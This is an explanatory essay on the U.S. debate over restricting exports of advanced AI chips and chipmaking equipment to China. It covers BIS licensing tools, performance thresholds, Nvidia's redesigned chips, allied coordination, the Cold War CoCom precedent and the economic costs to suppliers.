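# Restrict first or build governance first: the U.S. dispute over AI chip export controls

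## What hawks and reformers disagree about

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for the sale of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The best known come from Nvidia and do the computing behind systems such as ChatGPT. Many people in Washington agree that China should not have these chips but disagree about what should happen first. Hawks want broad restrictions at once and would close the gaps later. Reformers want a stronger agency, clearer law, agreements with allies and ways to check where chips end up before any further restrictions, or at least want restrictions to expand only as fast as these measures allow. Neither camp is an organisation, and several leading figures hold parts of both views.

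### How an export control works

An export control is a legal limit on what may leave a country, who may receive it and what they may use it for. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which have both commercial and military uses, and issues the export licenses. BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These powers cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Act also allows BIS to bring a rule into force without first publishing a draft and taking comments, as BIS noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Officials can therefore restrict exports first and consult afterwards, but they have no similar way to speed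 up training inspectors or persuading the Dutch government to cooperate.

The basic instrument is the licence requirement, which bars a shipment to a given place, user or use unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) permits it. The review policy determines how hard that permission is to get. Officials may presume denial unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, presume approval, or weigh each application on its facts, which is called case-by-case review. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations the rule covered. Morgan Lewis' briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a change in January 2026, when BIS moved certain chips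 bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review under strict conditions. Exporters still needed a licence. A government can thus loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing which chips it covers.

The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by type of good. BIS lists foreign organisations and people whose activities it judges contrary to U.S. security or foreign policy, and exporters then need a licence to send them specified American items. This requirement applies only to buyers named on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the case of Honor, a business that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold in November 2020 to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. Huawei reportedly transferred some of its research teams and technology with the sale. BIS did not list Honor, which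 resumed licensing American technology.

A fourth tool, the foreign direct product rule, puts goods made in other countries under U.S. control if their makers relied on American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS widened it to cover any firm worldwide that used such inputs to make chips for Huawei, so a factory in Taiwan needed U.S. permission to deliver those chips to China. In 2024 BIS extended the rule to more chips and to the tools for making them. The rule gives the United States power over companies in allied countries whether or not their governments agree, so it comes up whenever hawks and reformers argue about allies.

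### Why AI chips, and how BIS measures them

BIS justified the controls in its 2023 rule by saying that advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of all of these. The Congressional Research Service also cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state seeks to use commercial advances for military purposes. An assurance that the buyer is a civilian company therefore means less in China than it would elsewhere.

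Chips are also practical to restrict. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. These companies depend on very sophisticated machinery and on a kind of fast memory that is itself scarce. China is badly placed to fill the gap. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would probably produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's flagship B300 chips in 2026, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Washington restricts only a small share of its technology exports to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

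Before 2022 BIS had gone after Chinese chip development mostly by naming companies. From October 2022 it also controlled chips by what they could do and where they were going, which spared officials the job of knowing every buyer. For that BIS needed a number. The one it has used since the 2023 rule is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, where each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The computation in AI models consists largely of this operation. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet usually includes the doubling already. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. For a chip with several processing units,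 BIS adds up the units' scores.

One example is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a page from a German university computing service, lists the larger version's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping part of the calculation. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as much, or 989.5 trillion. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the score is the same and a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

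A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The second test is for smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets it if its silicon measures about 270 square millimetres or less. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, so it must be using the 1,600 figure.

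TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with fewer processing cores than the H100, which kept it under the TPP thresholds, but gave it very fast memory. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference, the running of a model after its training. Any such threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it. Hawks conclude that BIS should set the threshold to cover more chips and update it often, while reformers conclude that BIS needs engineers who can anticipate the next chip.

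### Four questions

| Question | Hawk | Reformer |
|---|---|---|
| When should the next restriction come? | Now | When BIS can enforce it, or in step with that |
| How widely should it reach? | Chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing, foreign subsidiaries | As far as officials can check and allies will follow |
| What must exist first? | Legal authority, most of which BIS already has | Enforcement capacity, allied agreement, verification under clear law |
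| What counts as success? | China has less computing power, and worse, than the United States | Chips stay with the users and in the places BIS approved |

Hawks want to restrict first because a delay would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Exporters complained to BIS that it had issued the October 2022 rule without enough consultation, and one suggested that such rules should take effect only after a delay. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. It conceded that it had expected some unintended effects, and said that it had published the rule in a form it could amend for that reason. This was a clear official defence of the hawks' approach, which is to restrict first, then hear objections and fix the rule. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, put the same view more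 bluntly on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

In the same exchange, exporters wanted BIS to publish proposals before final rules, as the government had generally done in an earlier reform of export controls. BIS replied that the goods in that reform were already under the State Department's arms-export rules, so they stayed restricted while officials consulted. Waiting is riskier when no restriction is in place, so the right order may differ from one control to the next. It may also depend on what buyers can get in the meantime. They can stockpile chips and machine parts but not rented computing time, though they can keep any model they train with it.

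Reformers seldom deny the stockpiling problem, but they object to where officials focus their effort. Christian Chung, a former U.S. intelligence officer, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025) that the country needs consistent execution of its existing rules more than it needs new ones. Issuing rules in haste also causes problems. One exporter told BIS that the agency had not seemed ready to advise the public shortly after the October 2022 rule came out. Another warned that smaller firms, unable to understand the text, would either break the rule unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. BIS disputed that the rule was so hard to understand, but simplified it.

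The camps divide less neatly over how broad controls should be. Hawks argue that a buyer blocked from one route will try another, so a ban on chips has to extend to chipmaking equipment and to remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them, usually by renting them from a data centre. Chris McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment together are among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. Joseph Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist in Washington, argues in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* for tight limits on military and surveillance uses and easier exports for medicine, climate science and academic research. He predicts that sweeping rules will send business to other jurisdictions and make it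 harder for officials to see where the technology goes. This is plausible, but he gives no example. Chung, also a reformer, would have BIS impose some licensing restrictions earlier and more broadly, provided that it has intelligence on smuggling networks to show where they are needed.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over whether the controls are succeeding, because the two sides measure success differently. In Open to Debate's 2025 public debate *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, the consultant Paul Triolo objected that the government had never clearly stated the goal of the controls, and said that Chinese companies were only about three months behind American ones. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, replied that the goal was to slow China down, that the three months referred to AI models, and that no expert thought China was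 that close to making the best chips. Feith uses the same measure as Gorman and explicitly rejects judging the controls by the American share of the Chinese chip market. By Feith's figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. These figures are good evidence that China has trouble making chips, but the gap reflects the controls on chipmaking tools at least as much as the ban on selling chips. The figures also don't show how many American chips China obtains by other routes.

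Diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a forbidden place or user, is one of those routes, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. Feith cites an estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median is about 660,000, or a third of all the computing power in the country. (H100-equivalents measure a mix of chips by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.) Feith counts the effort that goes into smuggling among the signs of "a policy that is biting". A reformer can take the same estimate as proof that the policy fails to keep chips out. Both readings can be right, since people smuggle chips only when they cannot buy them legally, and a third of China's computing power is a large share to get past the controls.

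### Three meanings of "governance first"

The call to build governance first includes at least three separate demands, which would take different amounts of time to meet and depend on different people.

One proposed reform is to make the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more capable. Chung describes BIS as short of staff and money, and says it punishes violations after the fact when it should be looking for them in advance. The first step would be to borrow about ten analysts and targeting specialists from the intelligence agencies, whose heads could arrange the loans by memorandum, with no new law or budget. BIS would then need secure offices and classified computer systems, which would require help from Congress. More staff would not remove every obstacle, because the Commerce Department must promote American exports as well as restrict them, and Chung blames that double mandate for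 stalling stronger measures.

Another demand is agreement with allies. Other countries make much of the equipment and many of the chips, so a restriction that only Americans observe may shift sales to foreign suppliers. Hoefer wants common thresholds and licences negotiated in advance with trusted partners, and cites the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct as signs that cooperation is possible. Both are weak precedents because they concern the safe development of AI and don't commit anyone to withholding chips. Chung offers a closer precedent, the committee through which Western governments quietly aligned their restrictions on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

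Feith also wants the allies aligned and complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China what American firms may not. Feith and the reformers disagree about what to do if the allies refuse. Feith would then use American authority over foreign-made products, through the foreign direct product rule or something like it. On this view, requiring allied consent first would give the Netherlands and Japan a veto. Yet Feith's own clearest example of a control that worked is the one on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, and the United States achieved it by coordinating with the Netherlands from 2019. That example also supports the reformers' case for coordination when an ally owns the chokepoint.

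The remaining demand is for verification backed by clear law. BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. What BIS can punish is also limited, because an exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew about the final use of its goods. Location verification, any technical way of checking that a chip is in the country it was licensed for, would give officials stronger evidence than a customer's word. Chung thinks that well-designed tools could do this without exposing commercial data.

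Half of the demand concerns the rules themselves. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip-licensing system issued that January, and did not formally replace it. Feith told the senators that, as a result, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of chips that their parent companies could not buy in China, until BIS issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. A location check would have found nothing wrong, because the chips were in countries where, on that reading of the rules, they were allowed to be.

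Triolo and Susan Thornton, a former senior American diplomat, argued against the controls as such, so their position falls outside the dispute over whether restriction or governance should come first. They come nearest to making a fourth "governance first" demand, for an understanding with Beijing before any further restriction. In the 2025 debate, Triolo said the controls had so far ruled out real collaboration with China on AI safety, and Thornton said the two countries need to cooperate to keep AI from doing great harm. But neither proposed a deal with Beijing as the first step towards restricting more.

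### Sales advocates, and people who want both

Reformers are easy to confuse with a third group, the sales advocates, because both tend to oppose new broad rules. Sales advocates think the United States gains by selling chips abroad, in some cases even to China, because other countries will then depend on American technology. In *Export Controls*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, former official William Reinsch describes the argument of David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, that if the world does not build on American chips, it will build on Chinese ones. The argument reminds Reinsch of the 1990s dispute over encryption exports. He accepts the principle but thinks Sacks was wrong to trust Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because enforcement officials expect technology to leak from those countries to Russia or China.

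Reinsch describes a perennial dilemma between controlling too much, which deprives American companies of revenue for research, and controlling too little, which arms adversaries. Sales advocates and hawks take opposite sides on how much to control, while reformers are concerned with the order in which to act. If BIS had all the staff it needed, the allies had signed an agreement and every chip reported its location, reformers would largely drop their objection to further restrictions. Sales advocates would still object, because even a perfectly enforced ban sends customers to Huawei. Triolo is hard to place, sharing the reformers' complaints about weak enforcement and the lack of multilateral agreement but also holding that controls spur Chinese firms to innovate, an objection that no amount of enforcement would address.

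Many people want both tighter rules and a rebuilt agency. Feith uses the same testimony to ask Congress for new restrictions and for scrutiny of whether BIS has the staff and technical expertise to do its work. The Institute for Progress asked BIS to block H20 shipments immediately, and it also wanted a government technical team and the tracking of exported chips. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, criticized BIS both for leaving a loophole open and for failing to enforce existing controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

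## 2022 to 2024: broad rules first, repairs afterwards

### The Cold War precedent

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Chung offers as a model for agreement on China. It eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO. Officials met in Paris to draw up lists of goods, such as computers and machine tools, that no member was to sell to the Soviet bloc. The members never made the arrangement a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and each decides for itself what to sell.

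*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Texas National Security Review*) found that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a short list of goods with clear military uses. During the thaw of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington urged its partners to tighten controls, even on ordinary personal computers. One breach also encouraged another when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, which had refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, learned that French firms were selling similar ones. Toshiba and a Norwegian firm, Kongsberg, then made the sale, and a Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. The U.S. Defense Department calculated that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics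 from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade.

Relations between the allies were at their worst when Washington tried to impose its rules on the others. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States sanctioned Poland and the Soviet Union and applied the sanctions to European companies too, some of which were working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts.

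Lind and Mastanduno expect joint controls on China to be even harder. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the country they were restricting, and the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10 per cent of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. They recommend a short list of controlled goods and advise against a formal new CoCom, which would force governments to choose sides. Hawks will dislike the short list. The advice against a formal body is just as awkward for reformers, because if further restrictions must wait for allied agreement and allies will not sign anything formal, the wait may be very long.

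This is one historical case, and Lind and Mastanduno concede that they cannot separate CoCom's effect from that of the Soviet economy, which made poor use of the technology it obtained. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), rejects the comparison because Cold War technologies were mostly large and slow to change, while chips are made by the millions and are easy to smuggle. But it adds that chipmaking machines are heavy, sell in small numbers and are hard to install and maintain, so CoCom is probably a better guide to controlling the machines than to controlling the chips.

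### Small yard, high fence

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted to avoid a Cold War embargo. He described the aim as a "small yard" with a "high fence". Under this approach, the government would severely restrict a few technologies with serious military uses and let other trade with China continue. A short list also leaves BIS with fewer licences to process and foreign governments with less trade to give up. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with the podcaster Jordan Schneider, Sullivan said that officials had considered the risk of retaliation before they issued the October 2022 controls, and had kept them narrow to avoid the kind of reaction that President Trump's 145 per cent tariffs later provoked.

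Sullivan also said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, whereas earlier administrations had been content to keep China a few generations behind. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that these aims are in tension. Officials treated chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, which brings in entire supply chains. Triolo has a point, because a government that wants the largest possible lead will always find another input to restrict, and the doctrine contained no test for when to stop.

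Officials argued throughout Biden's term about how broad the controls should be. A former official told Lind and Mastanduno of fighting every day "to restrict the size of the yard", and named the Defense Department and the armed forces among those pushing for broader controls. In Congress, Marco Rubio, then a senator, called the administration's controls porous, and other Republicans complained of loopholes. Economic interests and allies created pressure against tighter controls. The administration gave the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their own factories in China, which preserved the coalition but weakened the embargo somewhat.

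The former official is anonymous and took one side in the argument, but the rules BIS issued are consistent with the account. Sullivan said on 23 October 2024 that "the yard is small, and we're not looking to expand it needlessly" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Six weeks later, BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment, several software tools, a class of memory chips and 140 companies to its restrictions.

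### What BIS restricted in October 2022

The first news came on 1 September 2022, when it emerged that Washington had told Nvidia and its rival AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes several weeks of confusion and criticism before BIS published the full rule on 7 October. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, divide it into five parts:

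- BIS required a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China. Through the foreign direct product rule this applied to every such chip in the world, because every chip factory uses some American equipment.
- It restricted American machines for making advanced processors, but only those machines for which no foreign company yet sold a substitute.
- It barred "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and companies among others, from servicing or otherwise supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence.
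- It restricted American parts and technology that Chinese companies could use to build chipmaking equipment of their own.
- It restricted foreign-made goods produced with American technology if they were going to Chinese supercomputers or to 28 named organisations.

For processors, "advanced" meant the 16/14-nanometre manufacturing generation or anything newer. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.) Rasser and Wolf explain that chipmakers switch to three-dimensional transistors at about this point, and that officials hoped to freeze Chinese manufacturing just before it. Triolo objects that nobody in the industry called 16/14 nanometres advanced in 2022, when the leading firms were already at 7 and 5. Both can be right, because officials set the threshold to hold back Chinese manufacturing rather than to match the leading firms.

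The Bureau of Industry and Security applied a presumption of denial to most licence applications. It reviewed equipment applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. It also issued a temporary general licence so that companies could keep making some parts in China for use elsewhere. The bureau cited urgency and took public comments only after issuing the rules, until 12 December. The equipment controls applied from the day of the announcement, the controls on U.S. persons five days later, and the controls on foreign-made products from 21 October. Chinese buyers therefore had at most two weeks to stockpile products that the United States could block on its own.

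### Acting before the Netherlands and Japan

The United States could not block everything on its own, because American, Dutch and Japanese companies together supplied 90 per cent of the machines needed to make advanced chips. American officials had been discussing restrictions with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden took office in January 2021, but they had not reached an agreement. The Netherlands already refused to let ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, sell them to China. It did not accept that older machines, which factories used overwhelmingly for commercial products, were a comparable threat. Japan was more sympathetic but would not act without the Dutch.

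Rasser and Wolf thought Washington was right not to wait. Nvidia was about to release the H100, a much better chip than its predecessor. The United States might have had more leverage later, when AI would need more computing power, but nobody could predict that reliably, since researchers were also looking for ways to train models with less. And by giving up American sales first, Washington showed the Dutch that it had "skin in the game". The danger was that foreign firms would fill the gap. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could offer substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, so Chinese factories might have them in 2023.

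The Dutch also had money at stake. ASM International expected the American rules alone to cut its sales in China by 40 per cent. China accounted for about 16 per cent of its revenue of roughly $1.7 billion, so the loss would be about $110 million a year. ASML, a far larger company, earned nearly 15 per cent of its revenue in China.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that an agreement could take up to nine months. In March 2023 the Netherlands agreed to restrict ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Japan's new rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American rule. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress", while facing the possibility of American controls on their products.

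According to Lind and Mastanduno, Chinese companies used the months between the American announcement and the allied rules to stockpile lithography machines, advanced chips and chemicals. They could not get extreme ultraviolet machines, so they bought deep ultraviolet ones. In September 2023 Huawei brought out the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC had made the processor on deep ultraviolet machines by multi-patterning, which means splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. The technique was already known, since TSMC had used it for its early 7-nanometre chips.

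The phone appeared the same month the Dutch restrictions took effect, so SMIC must have developed the process on machines it already had. The phone is therefore poor evidence of what the 2023 stockpile made possible. The stockpile matters more for volume, because each extra machine lets SMIC make more chips of a generation the controls were meant to stop it from making.

In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over certain advanced lithography machines no matter how little American content they contained. The Dutch government took over licensing for some of these older ASML machines in September 2024. By the end of that year, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, both the Netherlands and Japan had restrictions equivalent to the American ones. But the allies had not copied the American ban on servicing advanced factories, and Washington was still asking ASML to stop maintaining machines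 it had already sold.

### The redesign cycle

BIS had more control over chips than over machines, but Nvidia found ways to keep selling. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing-speed score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as the later TPP, and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect is the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100, its best chip until the H100 arrived, scored 4,992 and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it just met both conditions.

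The rules restricted only chips that reached both the performance and link-speed limits, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It slowed the A100's link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which became the H800. (CSIS gives the H800's link speed as 300; other accounts usually give 400.) The H800 was legal even though it kept the H100's performance score, which was far above the limit.

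| Nvidia chip | Speed score | Link, gigabytes per second | Sale to China under the 2022 limits | Sale to China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300 or 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
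| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence needed |

The slower link was a handicap, though how much of one is uncertain. One AI expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Chinese companies evidently still wanted the chips, since they ordered more than $5 billion worth from Nvidia for 2023 and 2024.

CSIS identifies two mistakes in the 2022 limits. Officials underestimated how far a company could get by using larger numbers of lower-grade chips, and they relied too heavily on interconnect speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough to trigger the licence requirement. This caught the A800 and H800. BIS also added the second test, for smaller but dense chips. CSIS describes this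 as lowering the limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower figure applies only to chips that are dense enough. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun trading far more chips.

The new rules also gave buyers some warning. BIS announced them on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). A company with stock on hand could ship a great deal in a month. BIS seems to have recognised this, because Nvidia told its investors on 24 October that the government had made the requirement effective immediately for its data-centre chips, which cut the window for those chips to about a week.

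That December, Raimondo publicly warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the limit so that China could still use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day". Nvidia was already preparing the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 2,368 (148 × 16), less than half the 4,800 limit. A chip scoring above 1,600 also required a licence if its performance density reached 5.92, but Nvidia used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which kept the H20's density to 2.9, about half that threshold. Since BIS no longer measured the interconnect, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed. It also added faster memory, which BIS had never limited.

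Memory turned out to matter a great deal because a processor can work only as fast as its data arrives, and in large AI systems the wait for data is often the bottleneck. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, shortens the wait by stacking memory chips in layers and placing them right next to the processor. According to CSIS, HBM delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second, compared with 25 for traditional memory. Only three companies sold it in 2023: SK Hynix, with 53 per cent of the market, Samsung, with 38, and the American firm Micron, with 9. With so few sellers, HBM was better suited to export controls than many of the goods BIS had already restricted.

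BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule banned sales to China of HBM2E, an enhanced version of the second generation, and anything more advanced. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on Samsung's. The CSIS analyst Gregory Allen wrote that Chinese firms had until then been able to buy HBM in massive volumes.

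The new limit applied to memory sold by itself. For about four months, BIS withheld fast memory from Huawei while Nvidia's Chinese customers could still buy it as part of an H20, which needed no licence until April 2025. The two sales are not equivalent, even if a hawk would call the second a loophole. Memory sold by itself helps Huawei build a rival to Nvidia, while an H20 gives a Chinese company computing power but leaves it dependent on Nvidia for more.

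The December rule also addressed a gap in the equipment controls. American toolmakers had been able to supply restricted Chinese factories from plants abroad, as long as no U.S. persons took part. BIS now claimed authority over foreign-made tools bound for the most sensitive factories if the tools contained even one chip made with American technology. Another change followed from a discovery at SMIC, where an overhead track carried silicon wafers between a factory barred from receiving American tools for advanced chips and one allowed to receive them for older chips. BIS told exporters to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign and to find out more before shipping.

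### Too loose, or too poorly prepared?

Hawks say this history shows that BIS set the limits too loosely and too late, while reformers say it shows that BIS wrote them without enough technical staff or allied support. The record favours different sides on chips and on chipmaking machines.

The hawks have the stronger case on chips. In October 2022, BIS could have made exceeding the 4,800 limit enough on its own to restrict a chip, as it did a year later, and the H800 would never have been legal to export to China. BIS did not need any ally's consent, because the foreign direct product rule already covered every advanced chip in the world. The looseness was also partly deliberate. The administration wanted American companies to keep selling less advanced products, and Sullivan wanted to avoid retaliation. More engineers at BIS would not have changed either aim.

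The reformers' point about expertise is too broad. An introduction to Slesinger's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* praises the October 2022 rule as "technologically literate", in contrast to the first Trump administration's moves against Chinese companies. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the government lost much of its technical knowledge of export controls when the second Trump administration gutted the National Security Council, the White House body that Sullivan had run. Some people in government clearly understood chips in 2022, even if too few of them worked at BIS. The failure to foresee how easily Nvidia could slow a link looks like a narrow gap in expertise.

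The pace of revision was a larger problem. Nvidia had the A800 ready within about a month of the first rule, and BIS took a year to restrict it. The December 2024 rule came fourteen months after that and did not restrict the H20. Allen complained that Chinese buyers never stop looking for loopholes, whereas the government had demonstrated only "the ability to do one update per year". Raimondo promised to control a new chip the next day, but there was no staff or procedure for doing so. Hawks who want thresholds to keep up with Nvidia need the permanent technical team that reformers ask for. Triolo also wants standing technical advice and regular updates, but partly so that BIS can lift controls on products once they are no longer advanced.

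On chipmaking machines, the evidence favours the reformers. A stricter American rule would not have restricted sales by ASML or Tokyo Electron unless Washington had also claimed authority over their products, which it was reluctant to do to allies. Chinese companies bought from them lawfully until the Dutch and Japanese governments acted. That does not mean the United States should have waited. Nearly two years of talks had produced nothing, while the Dutch agreed five months after Washington went ahead. If BIS had waited for the Dutch to agree, Chinese factories could have stockpiled American machines too. A joint announcement would have been better than waiting or acting alone, but there is little sign that the Dutch were ready for one in October 2022.

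Huawei reportedly used shell companies to have TSMC make 2 million chiplets, which are pieces of a larger processor, for its Ascend AI chips. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so this was enough for up to a million processors. The restriction was already in place, and TSMC stopped production when it discovered who the customer was. Better checks on customers might have helped prevent this large failure, but stricter thresholds or earlier rules would not have.

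### What the controls cost American suppliers

BIS did not publish a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 rule, according to Triolo. The most careful estimate of costs comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and covers a different instrument, the Entity List and two related lists. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American companies when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of these lists. They collected the listings of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes by hand and matched them with a commercial database of supplier relationships and their start and end dates.

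To measure how investors reacted, the researchers examined 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a customer of one of 156 American companies. They compared each American company's share price with the price predicted by standard market models, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. The shares lost 2.5 per cent more than predicted, or $857 million for the average company. Multiplied by 156, that comes to about $130 billion.

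The analysis of sales and jobs covers the period from three years before a listing to three years after. It compares each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. Tariffs and other trade disputes hit both groups, so a difference between them probably came from the listings.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
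|---|---|
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Number of employees | down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
| Cash flow | down by 20% of its average |
| Capital spending | no significant change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on a list | up 50–75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | down 60–68% |

Companies were thus giving up more business than the law required. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or feared being held liable if an unlisted customer passed the goods to a listed one. Hawks might welcome the extra caution, but a reformer would see it as harm caused by unclear law, since companies that cannot tell which sales are safe will give up lawful ones. The suppliers also failed to replace the business they lost, finding no significant number of new customers in the United States or allied countries in the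 three years after a listing.

The listed Chinese companies adapted more easily. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue after the listings, especially those in U.S.-allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues give ASML's sales to China as an example.

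Triolo cites the study in arguing that the October 2022 controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment, but its evidence is too limited to support that claim. The study covers listings of individual companies, not limits on whole classes of chips and machines, and its share-price and accounting data end in 2022. It also does not estimate the security benefits to the United States, so it cannot show that the costs were too high. Its findings about foreign suppliers are more relevant to whether the United States should restrict sales before reaching agreement with its allies. When the United States restricted a Chinese buyer without its allies, some of the lost American sales seem to have gone to companies in those countries.

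## January 2025: a worldwide licensing system and the dispute over DeepSeek

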